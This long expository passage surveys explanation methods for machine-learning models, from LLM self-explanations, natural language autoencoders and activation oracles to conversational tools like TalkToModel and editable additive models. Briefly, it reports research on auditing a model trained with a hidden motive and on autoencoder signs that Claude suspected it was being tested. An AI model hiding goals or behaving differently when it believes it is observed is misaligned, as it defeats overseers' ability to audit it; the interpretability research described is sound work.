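These results are compatible with the failures on planted hints. Mayne and colleagues averaged over ordinary cases, in which features such as age or blood pressure often influence the model and the explanation often cites them. The hint tests measure how often the explanation omits one particular cause. An account of the pneumonia model that left out asthma would still score well on average, because few patients have asthma. Mayne and colleagues warn that an average may not be enough when safety depends on the worst case.

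An explanation can also help with prediction even if it doesn't describe the model's computation. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer, then measured again how much the explanations improved prediction.

| Family of the model to predict | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another family's explanations |
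|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Explanations written by other models, with no access to the original model's computation, produced about nine-tenths of the gain. Most of the benefit therefore comes from a sensible account of why a capable model might give the answer.

### Can models introspect?

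Researchers dispute whether models can introspect, and Mayne and colleagues take the remaining tenth as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. Part of the advantage of a model's own explanations could come from a chain of thought that the outside model never saw. But the Gemma 3 models write no such reasoning beforehand, and their own explanations still did better than an outside model's by 1.7 percentage points.

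Herrewijnen and colleagues argue, by contrast, that a model's explanation of its prediction is unlikely to be real introspection, because the model generates both by the same process and has no information about that process.

The small advantage is compatible with either view. The same weights produce the explanation and the later answers, so an unusual tendency to emphasize age could lead a model to both write about age and act on it without inspecting its own computation.

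People's reports about themselves have similar problems. Johansson and colleagues asked participants to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly swapped the faces. Many participants didn't notice and gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the researchers could expose this only because they had a separate record of the original choice. For a language model, the closest thing to such a record is the numbers inside it.

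### Translating the numbers inside

As a language model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called an *activation*, at every position. A *natural language autoencoder* is meant to describe an activation in English. Anthropic published the method in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026).

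The method uses two modified copies of the model. The first, the *verbalizer*, receives an activation h and writes a few short paragraphs. The second, the *reconstructor*, reads only those paragraphs and produces an activation ĥ. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the squared distance between h and ĥ. The researchers report the quality of the reconstruction as

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − m‖²)

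where m is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Anthropic's autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Because this objective doesn't require readable English, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries Claude had written of the text leading up to each activation, then penalized the verbalizer for straying from the style of those summaries. In early experiments without the summaries, the text in some runs became garbled even as the reconstruction improved.

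These texts can reveal something about the model. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the text for the activation at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the text and changed related words to match. They then turned both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activation. When they made this addition strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the change worked only about half the time.

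The method also helped researchers investigate why an early version of the same model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages. The autoencoder's texts referred to that language well before the model's reply began, as if the user were a foreign speaker. This made the researchers suspect the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with responses left in the original language.

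Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), describes a test on a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. Automated auditors without access to the model's training data discovered the motive 12% to 15% of the time with the autoencoder and less than 3% of the time with other tools.

### What a good reconstruction proves

When the reconstructor recovers an activation well, the text must contain information that distinguishes this activation from others, but individual statements in the text may still be false.

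Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, compared the texts with the passages that the models had been reading. In four autoencoders that Anthropic released for public models, more than 75% of the claims contradicted the passage or had no support in it. One passage gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but an autoencoder's text offered "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell". Yet the texts still contained plenty of information about the passages, much of it in false statements. A language model that read only the texts could pick a passage's true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time.

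A claim that the passage doesn't support could still be true of the model, which may represent something the passage doesn't mention. But training doesn't seem to remove the false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. When Lek and colleagues trained three autoencoders of their own, unsupported claims became more common as the reconstruction improved.

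The reconstruction score can also fail to reward a true statement. Lek and colleagues imagine four equally likely activations of length 1, pointing up, down, left and right. A text that correctly says "left or right" rules out two of them. But the smallest expected squared error is

2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of the activations that fit the text. Left and right average to zero, and so do all four directions, so the error is 2 with or without the text. Lek and colleagues devised a training method that can reward partial information of this kind, and it slowed the growth in unsupported claims.

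Šekrst and Geld made a more basic objection in October 2026: a description can pick out an activation without explaining what the activation does. They imagine a description saying that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first half. If so, the score would stay the same without the second half, and could stay the same if the second half said instead that the model was estimating the reader's social class. They compare such a description to a witness who describes a suspect well enough for the police to find them but doesn't know what the suspect did.

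Testing what an activation does requires changing it and watching the output. Šekrst and Geld give an example from earlier research in which Claude had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. A component that seemed to represent Texas became active before Claude answered "Austin". When researchers replaced it with a component for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". If they had been wrong about the component's role, the answer probably would not have changed this way.

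The rabbit experiment seems to answer the objection, because editing the text changed the rhyme. Šekrst and Geld reply that the evidence came from the change in the rhyme, and that the reconstruction score could not have provided it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones did. But the pattern was noisy, and the claims were about the passage, not about what the model was doing with it.

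The two sides partly agree. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend treating the texts as hypotheses and confirming them by other means, as they did with the faulty training data, but Šekrst and Geld argue that there are no other means where the method would be most valuable. For example, the autoencoder's texts sometimes suggested that Claude suspected it was being tested, even when its written reasoning didn't mention this. These suggestions generally became less common when the researchers made the test prompts more realistic. This shows that something in the model responds to the difference between tests and real use. It may be a belief about being tested, or only a response to artificial wording.

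Experiments on explaining behavior support the objection. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave the model Qwen3-8B 30 questions with a black square beside each correct answer, followed by one with the square beside a wrong answer. When the model got the last question wrong, a judge used the autoencoder's text to decide whether the square had misled the model. The judgments improved only early in the autoencoder's training, although its reconstruction of the model's activations kept improving. Rewarding the autoencoder for true claims made its texts more accurate but didn't improve these judgments. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) likewise reports that a better reconstruction of activations doesn't necessarily reproduce the model's behavior better.

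Karvonen and colleagues tested whether an autoencoder's texts help predict how a change to the prompt will affect a model's behavior. A predictor received a conversation and a proposed edit, such as renaming the inputs of the random-number function, and estimated whether the edit would change the behavior. It did no better with the texts than with the conversation alone. The texts usually described both the factor being edited and the behavior, but among the edits that changed the behavior, they stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

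### Activation oracles and training for self-explanation

An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about an activation. Its training examples pair activations with questions whose answers the researchers already know from the surrounding text. A natural language autoencoder may never mention asthma, but someone using an oracle could ask whether the model being studied is treating asthma as a sign of low risk.

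The question can also prompt a plausible guess. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their oracles gave confident but made-up answers, and that rewording a question could shift the scores by about 10%. In Karvonen and colleagues' prediction test, an oracle helped no more than the autoencoder.

Another approach is to train the original model to describe itself correctly. Pres and colleagues propose adding a term to the training objective that rewards agreement between a model's behavior and its description of that behavior. Training can increase agreement by changing the description to fit the behavior, which makes the explanation more faithful, or by changing the behavior to fit the description. If a model uses both age and asthma but cites only age, the first change would add asthma to the explanation, and the second would stop the model from using asthma.

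Karvonen and colleagues showed models their own conversations, asked whether a particular edit would have changed what they did, and trained them on the measured results. The models got better at answering such questions about new conversations and about planted hints, which this training had not included. Earlier training on hints had transferred poorly. One method gained 35 percentage points on hints but only 2 on ordinary test questions.

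These models answer yes or no about a cause someone else has suggested, and anyone with access to the model could find the answer by making the edit. An open-ended explanation would be more useful because it could reveal a cause nobody had thought to test. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to write such explanations, with mixed results.

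## The view that people should question the model until they understand it

If a short explanation of a model has to leave something out, its reader can't tell whether the missing part matters. Weld and Bansal propose that people should be able to ask further questions and "drill down until they are satisfied". Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A full account of a complex model is too long to follow, so any explanation that people can use leaves something out.
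2. What it can safely leave out depends on what the person already knows and wants to find out.
3. No designer or program can fully predict that.
4. So people need a way to ask for whatever is missing.

The printout of 14,901 numbers illustrates the first premise. To illustrate the second, Weld and Bansal compare a family denied a mortgage because of their credit score with an engineer looking for a bug in the scoring model, who needs different facts. As for the third, a program could keep a record of what each user knows, but Weld and Bansal expect that users would still have unanticipated questions.

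An experiment on teaching people to recognize birds gives the second premise some support. Ferguson, Batra and colleagues (2021) report in *Reframing explanation as an interactive medium* that people who saw which details separate one species from another later identified 78.8% of birds correctly, compared with 74.3% for people who saw only which parts of the photograph mattered for the species itself and 71.1% for people who got no explanation. The experiment tested what people learned about birds rather than about the model, but they did better when the explanation addressed a particular alternative. After more than three years of work for the US defense research agency DARPA, the team concluded that fixed explanations had limited benefits and began to treat explanation as an interactive process.

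Weld and Bansal list the follow-ups that a system should support. Suppose a model rates a pneumonia patient "low risk" because of the patient's age and normal temperature. The doctor could ask why the model didn't choose "high risk", ask for more detail about one group of patients, or ask which past cases most influenced the forecast. The doctor could also ask for an explanation in different terms, ask for the smallest change that would alter the forecast, or change the patient's data and rerun the model. If the doctor removed asthma from the patient's data, the predicted risk would go up, and the mistake would be obvious. The last follow-up on the list is correcting the model.

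The argument shows that people should be able to question the model, but not that they will keep asking until they understand it. They may stop when they only feel that they do.

### What practitioners want

For *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (2022), Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues interviewed 26 people who regularly used explanations of models in their work. Fourteen were doctors who also did research, and twelve were policy researchers studying financial decisions such as loan approvals. All of them had used methods like LIME and SHAP. Eleven said they understood the technical details of LIME, and nobody understood the details of any other method.

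Twenty-five participants disliked that they couldn't converse with the explanation, and 24 wanted some form of dialogue. Many imagined treating the model like a colleague and asking it to justify a diagnosis. Asked what such a dialogue should offer, 24 wanted to avoid learning commands, 23 wanted to ask follow-up questions without repeating the context, and 17 wanted the system to choose the explanation method for them.

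Twenty-four interviewees also wanted the system to report how accurate its explanations were. One complained, "I don't know anything about how correct the explanation is!" Conversation alone doesn't provide that information. The interviews are good evidence of what experienced users find frustrating, but they can't show that dialogue would improve anyone's decisions.

### The moves in an explanation dialogue

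Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, studied 398 explanation dialogues to find out how people explain things to each other. The dialogues came from journalists' interviews, US Supreme Court hearings, question sessions on Reddit and conversations with chatbots. The team labeled each remark by its function, such as "why question" or "counterargument", and worked out which kinds of remark could follow which.

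| After | The next move can be |
|---|---|
| A question | The explainer answers it or asks what the questioner means |
| An explanation | The questioner accepts it, asks a follow-up question or disputes it |
| An objection | The other side accepts it, argues back or explains further |

A dispute forms a smaller dialogue inside the larger one, which resumes when the dispute ends. A question on a new topic starts a new dialogue. Disputes were common in conversations between people, except on Reddit, but very rare in conversations between people and chatbots.

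Madumal and colleagues then tested the scheme on 14 people playing a railway-building board game. A program tracked the opponent's eye movements to predict where the opponent would build, and a hidden researcher turned its predictions into chat messages. In one exchange, the player rejected a prediction and wrote that the opponent was heading for El Paso. The researcher accepted the objection and described a likely route there.

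The scheme fitted 96 of the 101 dialogues. In the other five, players made moves out of turn, such as starting an argument before the previous exchange had finished. This result is less impressive than it looks because the hidden researcher was following the scheme, so half of each conversation was bound to fit.

The scheme also has no step for checking whether the questioner has understood. In an earlier theoretical model by the philosopher Douglas Walton, the explainer examines the questioner after the explanation, but Madumal and colleagues didn't find this step in their data. In their scheme, the dialogue can end as soon as the questioner accepts the explanation.

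### TalkToModel

Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, built a system that answers typed questions about any model that sorts rows of a table into classes. In their main example, the model predicts diabetes.

Suppose a user asks what the diabetes model predicts for patients over 30, and what it would predict if their body mass index (BMI) were 10 points higher. A language model translates the question into commands: select the patients over 30, get their predictions, add 10 to their BMI, and get the predictions again. The system runs these commands on the diabetes model and puts the results into prewritten sentences. The user learns that the model predicts diabetes for 53.2% of these patients now and would predict it for 69.9% after the change.

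The user can then ask how important BMI is "for the over thirty group". TalkToModel runs an explanation method such as LIME or SHAP on each of these patients and reports that BMI ranks 2.86 on average among eight features. If the user asks what the model gets wrong, the system searches for groups with many errors and finds, for example, 53 patients for whom the model is wrong 62.3% of the time. Special commands look up the last group or operation, so the user can write "these people" or "what about men?"

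The weak point is translating questions into commands. To train the translation, Slack and colleagues generated 20,000 to 40,000 pairs of questions and commands for each dataset. Their best version produced exactly the right commands for 76.8% of test questions about diabetes, 66.4% about criminal reoffending and 63.5% about credit. For questions that needed a combination of commands not in the training data, these figures fell to 51.2%, 24.1% and 44.6%. If a question is mistranslated, the user can get a correct answer to a different question. As a safeguard, the replies restate the conditions, such as "age greater than 30", much as TEIRESIAS translated an expert's new rule back into English for approval.

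A newer design replaces both the translator and the prewritten sentences with one language model that chooses among 11 functions and describes the results in its own words. *SimXAI* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds this design to TalkToModel's existing explanations. In a study with 30 people, users completed tasks more accurately and in fewer turns than with the original TalkToModel. But letting the model word its own replies introduces a new source of error. On two test sets, 6.4% and 8.5% of the replies were not fully supported by the result the function returned.

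### Finding information and predicting the model

Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with a popular dashboard that offers similar analyses through menus and charts. They recruited 45 health workers, most with no experience of machine learning, and 13 machine-learning professionals. Everyone used each tool to answer five multiple-choice questions about the diabetes model.

| Group | Tool | Questions answered | Correct, of those answered |
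|---|---|---|---|
| Health workers | Dashboard | 74.7% | 66.1% |
| Health workers | TalkToModel | 86.2% | 91.8% |
| Professionals | Dashboard | 73.8% | 62.5% |
| Professionals | TalkToModel | 93.9% | 100% |

The median time per question was 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 with the dashboard, and 73% of the health workers said they would be more likely to use TalkToModel in future.

These are large differences, but participants were asked for facts that both tools could display, such as whether glucose mattered more than age for patient 49. Almost half of the health workers' errors with the dashboard came on two questions that required them to find the right tab, select a patient and rank the features. The study therefore shows that conversation makes information easier to find. If SHAP had ranked glucose and age wrongly, a participant who repeated its ranking would still have scored a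 point.

*InterroLang* (Feldhus, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applies the same approach to models that classify text, for instance as offensive or harmless. It adds commands that highlight important words, find similar training examples or write out a reason in English. Its best translator identified the right command for 79% to 84% of the questions that participants typed. The ten students who rated the answers found 69% of the summaries of the model's mistakes helpful, but only 27% of the answers that tried to edit a text enough to change the model's classification.

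Feldhus and colleagues also tested whether explanations helped people guess how the model had classified a text. After each explanation, participants could either guess or see another. They typically saw about four explanations and guessed correctly in 84% to 95% of cases, depending on the types of explanation they had seen. Accuracy was highest for reasons written in English.

This evidence is weak. It comes from only six participants, four of whom were authors of the paper, and no group guessed without explanations. Also, the written reasons came from a separate language model that was told the verdict and asked to justify it. A sentence about the insults in a text reveals that the verdict was "offensive", even if the classifier based its verdict on something else. In some cases the explanations led participants to the wrong guess.

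*Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems* (Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues, 2024) reports a better-controlled experiment. Two groups received the same explanations of a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. One group read all the explanations in a report, while the other chose questions from a list and saw the answers one at a time in a chat window. Both groups later had to predict the model's output for ten people without help. The researchers kept data from 107 of the 200 participants. Among these, the question group predicted the model's output significantly better (p = 0.004), although its members did not feel they understood the model any better.

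The most successful participants asked especially often what would happen if one fact about a person changed. These questions may have helped them, or people already better at the task may have asked more such questions. But both successful and unsuccessful participants rated this kind of question the least useful.

A person who can predict a model's output may still fail to notice when it is wrong. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment on loan decisions as evidence that conversational explanations can make people accept recommendations too readily. It also reports a small preliminary study of whether people notice a model's errors. The 42 participants worked with a readable model of bicycle rentals that the researchers had deliberately trained on too little data. Everyone saw charts of how the model used each feature.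 Some could also question a chatbot, while others had a page of written answers to common questions.

Both groups made better forecasts than the faulty model, with an average error of 99 rentals compared with the model's 121. When asked where the model was most wrong, participants chose the right range of values about 33% of the time, compared with 17% expected from guessing. The researchers found no difference between the chatbot and the written answers on either measure. With so few participants, many of whom made little use of the help, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

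### Reading too much into an explanation

A follow-up question can show that someone has already misunderstood. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about a model that scored applications for a higher credit-card limit. The participants saw three explanations of one applicant's score: a SHAP list, the smallest changes that would raise the score to a target, and curves. Each curve showed how the score would change if one feature varied and the others stayed the same.

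The participants mostly understood what each explanation showed. But when the researchers asked about something it did not show, the participants usually didn't notice and made up an answer. Four assumed that a negative number in the SHAP list showed which way to change the feature. One reasoned that three features had contributed negatively, so their values must be too low. Bilodeau and colleagues proved this inference unsafe. All nine participants judged a feature's importance to the current score from the shape of its curve, which doesn't measure it.

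More information did not reliably help. When participants saw all three explanations together, some used one to confirm what they had misread in another. An ordinary chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation also left many of the mistakes uncorrected, because it never told people their earlier reading was wrong.

Explanation Navigator adds that correction. For each question, it works out what the user wants to know and checks a handwritten description of what the current explanation can and can't show. If someone looking at the curves asks which feature matters most, the system first explains that a curve shows how the score responds to changes in one feature, not how much that feature contributed to the current score. It then provides the SHAP list, which addresses the question.

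Xuan and colleagues tested the system online with 316 people. One group saw only an explanation with a short note about its meaning. A second group could also question a chatbot that pointed out the explanation's limits, and a third used the full system, which also supplied a better explanation. Everyone then answered ten questions about new applicants, without the chatbot's help. The right answer to six of the questions was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows how often people recognized this.

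| Explanation | No chatbot | Limits only | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP list | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

Some of the improvement might come from a learned habit of choosing "cannot tell". More than three-quarters of the questions that people put to the chatbots went beyond what the explanation could show, so these participants had often read that it couldn't answer them. But users of the full system were not choosing "cannot tell" indiscriminately, because they also did better on the four questions that had an answer. With the SHAP list, their accuracy on these was 80.4%, against 67.6% without a chatbot.

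The larger study had no group that used an ordinary chatbot, so the evidence that such a chatbot isn't enough comes from the nine interviews. Even with the full system, people got more than a third of the unanswerable questions wrong. The system taught them to read an explanation correctly, which doesn't help if the explanation misrepresents the model.

### When every answer comes from the same method

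The main objection to this approach is that conversation gives people no new access to the model. If LIME or SHAP gives a misleading explanation, a chatbot that relies on it will repeat it in friendlier words. Lakkaraju and colleagues acknowledge that existing methods can give different results when they are rerun or the case changes slightly, and that these faults will probably carry over into dialogue. Nguyen and colleagues measured whether their chatbot reported each explanation accurately, but left open whether the explanation was faithful to the model.

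A doctor treating the patient on two drugs that cancel each other out might ask a SHAP-based chatbot about each drug in turn and learn that both lower the chance of recovery. Because the answers agree, the doctor is satisfied and stops both drugs instead of one. But both answers came from the same list, so their agreement is not evidence that they are right, and the experiment with misplaced heatmaps showed that feeling satisfied is not evidence either.

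TalkToModel tries to reduce the problem by choosing the best of several explanations. It runs LIME with four different settings, runs SHAP, and scores each resulting list by

change(1) + change(2) + … + change(K)

where change(k) is how much the model's output moves, on average, when the system randomly shifts the k features that the list ranks highest, and K is half the number of features. A list that ranks irrelevant features at the top gets a low score. But the score depends only on the order of the features, so a list with every plus and minus sign reversed would score just as well. Nor does the best of five lists have to be a good one.

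A stronger reply is that some questions can be answered without these methods. If the doctor asks what the model predicts when the patient stops only drug A, the system can change that one fact and run the model, which outputs 1, meaning recovery. If the doctor asks about stopping both drugs, it outputs 0. These answers are faithful because they are the model's own outputs, and together they show what the SHAP list did not. The most successful participants in the study by Mindlin and colleagues favored such questions.

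So the objection is right about summaries of what mattered, but much weaker against questions that rerun the model. It is hard to know which of these questions to ask. A doctor who suspects that asthma is affecting the recommendation can test this with one question, but nobody will ask about every pair of features that might interact as the two drugs do.

TalkToModel can search for groups with many errors even if the user suspects nothing beforehand, but it finds errors by comparing forecasts with recorded outcomes. In the pneumonia records, asthmatics did die less often, so their low scores would not have counted as errors. The doctor would have had to know that asthma is dangerous and think to ask about it.

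## The view that people should correct the model's reasons

A doctor who questions a model may discover that it treats asthma as a sign of low risk, but questioning the model doesn't change it, so the next patient with asthma will still get a low risk score. A second proposal is to show people the model's reasons and change the model when they correct those reasons.

People usually correct a model by giving it a *label*, the right answer for one case. Suppose a program files a colleague's email about baseball under "work". The user can relabel it "personal", but Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022) point out in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* that this gives her no direct control over which words the program relies on. The program may learn to treat the colleague's name as a sign of personal mail.

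A label helps even less when the model is right for a bad reason, because it only confirms the answer. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) trained a network to recognize handwritten digits after adding a gray square to a corner of each image. The shade of the square depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. The network got 99.6% of the training images right, so the problem showed only in the test images, where it got 55% right. A network trained without the squares got 98% of the training images and 96% of the test images right.

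More labels may not help either. Ross and colleagues also made small colored images in two classes. In the first class, the four corners always had the same color, and three pixels in the top row always had different colors. Neither was ever true in the second class. Because both rules fit every label, a model could not learn from more labels of this kind which rule the researchers had in mind, but a person could explain it in one sentence.

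Correcting a model's reasons works only if the reasons people see are faithful, meaning that the model actually uses them. It also requires a way to turn an objection into a change in the model's calculations.

### Models that people can edit

The change is easiest to make in an *additive model*, which replaces each weight in a logistic regression with a curve:

s = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

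The model converts the total s into a probability as before. In a logistic regression, every extra year of age adds the same amount to the total, but in an additive model, age can matter little before 50 and a great deal after 80. A doctor can see this in the curve for age. The curves are the whole calculation, so they are a faithful account of it. The readable model that Caruana and colleagues trained on the pneumonia records was an additive model.

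Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, built an editor, GAM Changer, that displays the curves and lets people redraw them. With a doctor's help, they used it to edit the pneumonia model. The predicted risk of death jumped between 86 and 87, so they replaced the jump with a gradual rise from age 81. After 100, the risk fell to the level of patients 30 years younger, so they raised it to match patients just under 100. They also set the effect of asthma to zero.

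In another model, which predicted whether children needed treatment for sepsis, the predicted risk dipped at temperatures of 103 to 104°F. The team suspected that doctors had delayed treating these children while waiting to see whether drugs would bring the fever down. They flattened the dip so that the model would not underestimate how sick such children were.

These edits are repairs. They apply to every later patient without any retraining, and redrawing one curve leaves the others as they were.

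It is harder to know whether an edit is right. The change for patients over 100 affected 28 people in the sample and produced two more false alarms, which lowered overall accuracy by 0.0004. But the sample came from the same records that produced the strange pattern. Removing the asthma effect would also make a model fit those records slightly worse, even though it would make the model safer.

So people have to use their own judgment, and they disagree. Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists to try the editor on a model that predicted whether people would repay a loan. The model gave applicants with almost no debt worse scores than applicants with a little. Five of the seven thought this made sense, because people without debt may have little experience of repaying it. Two of the five removed the pattern anyway, one of them because they thought a model shouldn't penalize people for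 having no debt. Another would not change it without asking finance experts. One participant worried about the editor: "Anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want".

Additive models are also limited in how they combine features. In the earlier example, each drug cures the patient alone but the two cancel out together, so no sum of one curve for drug A and one for drug B can give the right answer. Some additive models include terms for pairs of features, which would solve this case, but nobody could read a term for every possible pair.

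### Should high-stakes decisions use only readable models?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use readable models instead of opaque ones with post-hoc explanations. A post-hoc explanation will be wrong in some cases, and users don't know which. When something goes wrong, they have to investigate two models instead of one.

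Rudin argues that readable models can be as accurate as others, at least for tables of data whose features mean something to people, though most people assume they are less accurate. COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict reoffending, takes more than 130 inputs, and its formula is secret. On data from one Florida county, a model with three rules was about as accurate. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offenses, and for anyone with more than three, and it predicts no arrest for everyone else.

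The short model is also easier to override sensibly. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge who could read the three rules would see that they leave out the crime's seriousness, and could consider it separately.

Rudin gives a general reason to expect readable models to perform well. Many different models often fit a limited amount of data about equally well, and the larger and more varied this set of models is, the more likely it is to contain a readable one. That such sets are often large is a conjecture, and even if a good readable model exists, finding it can be computationally very hard. The pneumonia records fit the pattern. The additive model that Wang and colleagues edited had an AUC of 0.853, close to the 0.86 of the neural networks in the original study, although the two figures come from separate tests.

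The argument is weaker where the inputs are pixels or words, since a short list of pixels doesn't explain why a model classified a photograph as it did. Rudin's answer is to define readability differently for each task. One example is a network that classifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training images. These networks have been about as accurate as the opaque ones they were built from. But the network learns what counts as similar, so a person can see which patches it matched but not why it matched them. For writing or answering questions in ordinary language, nobody has built a readable model that performs nearly as well as large language models.

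Rudin concedes that some high-stakes tasks might need an opaque model, but had not encountered one in years of work on health, justice, energy and finance. One of Rudin's proposals allows for such tasks by forbidding an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions only if a readable one performs equally well. This rule is sensible for scores computed from tabular data, but it does not address how to correct a model that has no readable substitute.

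### Changing the weight of a word

Kulesza and colleagues introduced *explanatory debugging* with EluciDebug, a program that sorts email using a model simple enough to adjust by hand. The program shows which words led it to choose a folder and how much each one counted. The user can then raise or lower a word's importance. Teso and colleagues describe this as the first framework to make explicit use of explanations in interactive learning.

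EluciDebug uses a *naive Bayes* classifier, which multiplies together the evidence from each word:

odds of "work" = prior odds × r₁ × r₂ × …

Here r is a word's frequency in work mail divided by its frequency in personal mail. In this example, the numbers are invented and the message about baseball has even prior odds of being about work. The word "team" is three times as common in work mail, and the colleague's name, Dana, is twice as common. "Inning" is four times as common in personal mail, so its r is ¼. The odds that the message is about work are therefore 3 × 2 × ¼ = 1.5, or a 60% chance.

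If the user relabels the message as personal, the program counts it as one more personal message containing "team", "Dana" and "inning". All three words then look slightly more personal, even though Dana's name is a good sign of work. If the user instead tells the program to ignore "team", the odds of work fall to 0.5, a 33% chance, and the evidence from Dana's name doesn't change.

This repairs the model, because the new weight applies to all later mail. The user is also unusually well placed to make the change, since nobody knows better which of her messages are personal. By contrast, a doctor who changes the weight on asthma could be wrong about the disease.

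Kulesza and colleagues also drew up principles for such systems. Explanations should be accurate and include everything important without overwhelming the user. Corrections should be easy to reverse, and the program should always act on them, because people who see their corrections ignored may stop making any. Teso and colleagues report that no general method satisfies all the principles. An email program that assigns one number to each word comes close, but a neural network has no such number for the user to change.

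### Penalizing a bad reason

For models of that kind, Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, proposed *explanatory interactive learning*, which repeats four steps:

1. The program picks a case, usually one that would be informative to learn about.
2. It predicts the answer and shows its reasons, for example as a list from LIME.
3. If the answer is wrong, the person supplies the right one. If the answer is right but the reasons are wrong, the person marks the features that shouldn't have counted.
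4. The program retrains the model with this feedback.

In the last step, the program has to turn "this feature shouldn't count" into something that training can use. Ross and colleagues had already found a way for neural networks, which was to add a penalty to the quantity that training minimizes:

L = E + λ₁ Σ (A × g)² + λ₂ Σ w²

E is the ordinary error, which is small when the model gives the right answers a high probability. The middle term is new. A is 1 if a person has marked a feature as irrelevant in a particular case and 0 if not. The *input gradient* g measures how fast the model's output changes when that feature changes slightly. (Precisely, it is the slope of the sum of the logarithms of the model's probabilities for all possible answers.) The last term is *regularization*, a standard penalty on large weights w. λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the two penalties count.

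Rudin mentions a network that picked up the word "portable" on x-rays, which described the equipment and not the patient's lungs. To illustrate the effect, suppose a simpler model has only two inputs: x₁ is +1 if there is a shadow on the lung and −1 if not, and x₂ is +1 if the x-ray is marked "portable" and −1 if not. The model computes s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and converts it into a probability p of illness. It trains on one ill patient, whose x-ray has both the shadow and the word, and one healthy patient, whose x-ray has neither.

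Weights of 2 and 2 give a total of 4 for the ill patient and −4 for the healthy one. Weights of 4 and 0 give the same totals, so the errors are identical. Regularization favors 2 and 2, because two moderate weights have a smaller sum of squares than one large one. Without correction, training would therefore produce the model that relies on the word.

Now a radiologist marks "portable" as irrelevant for both patients. In this model, the gradient for x₂ is w₂(1 − 2p), so the penalty is zero if w₂ is zero. The table uses λ₁ = 0.02 and λ₂ = 0.001.

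| | Weights 2 and 2 | Weights 4 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| Regularization | 0.008 | 0.016 |
| Total without the correction | 0.044 | 0.052 |
| Penalty for using "portable" | 0.149 | 0 |
| Total with the correction | 0.193 | 0.052 |
| Forecast for a new patient with a shadow but no "portable" | 50% | 98% |

The correction reverses the order, and the preferred model now detects the new patient's illness. The correction is a repair because it changes the weights for everyone.

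Ross and colleagues reason that if an explanation faithfully describes the model's behavior, constraining the explanation should change the behavior too. The explanation is faithful for a model with two weights, but it may not be for a flexible network. A gradient describes the effect of small changes, but an x-ray either has the word or doesn't. The network's output could stay flat near −1 and near +1 and jump in between, where no x-ray falls. The gradient on real x-rays, and therefore the penalty, would then be close to zero, even though the network still used the word.

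The penalty also requires someone to notice the bad reason. When nobody does, Ross and colleagues suggest training a series of models, each penalized for relying on the features that the earlier ones used most. Experts can then choose among several models that are about equally accurate for different reasons.

### Correcting the data instead

When a person marks a feature as irrelevant, Teso and Kersting's method, CAIPI, makes several copies of the case. In each copy, it keeps the answer the same but replaces the feature's value with a random one or one from another example. It then adds these *counterexamples* to the training data and retrains the model.

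In the x-ray example, CAIPI would add an ill patient with a shadow but no "portable", and a healthy patient with "portable" but no shadow. The model with weights 2 and 2 gives both a 50% chance of illness, so its total error rises from 0.036 to 1.42. The model with weights 4 and 0 has an error of only 0.07 after the addition, so training now selects it without any special penalty.

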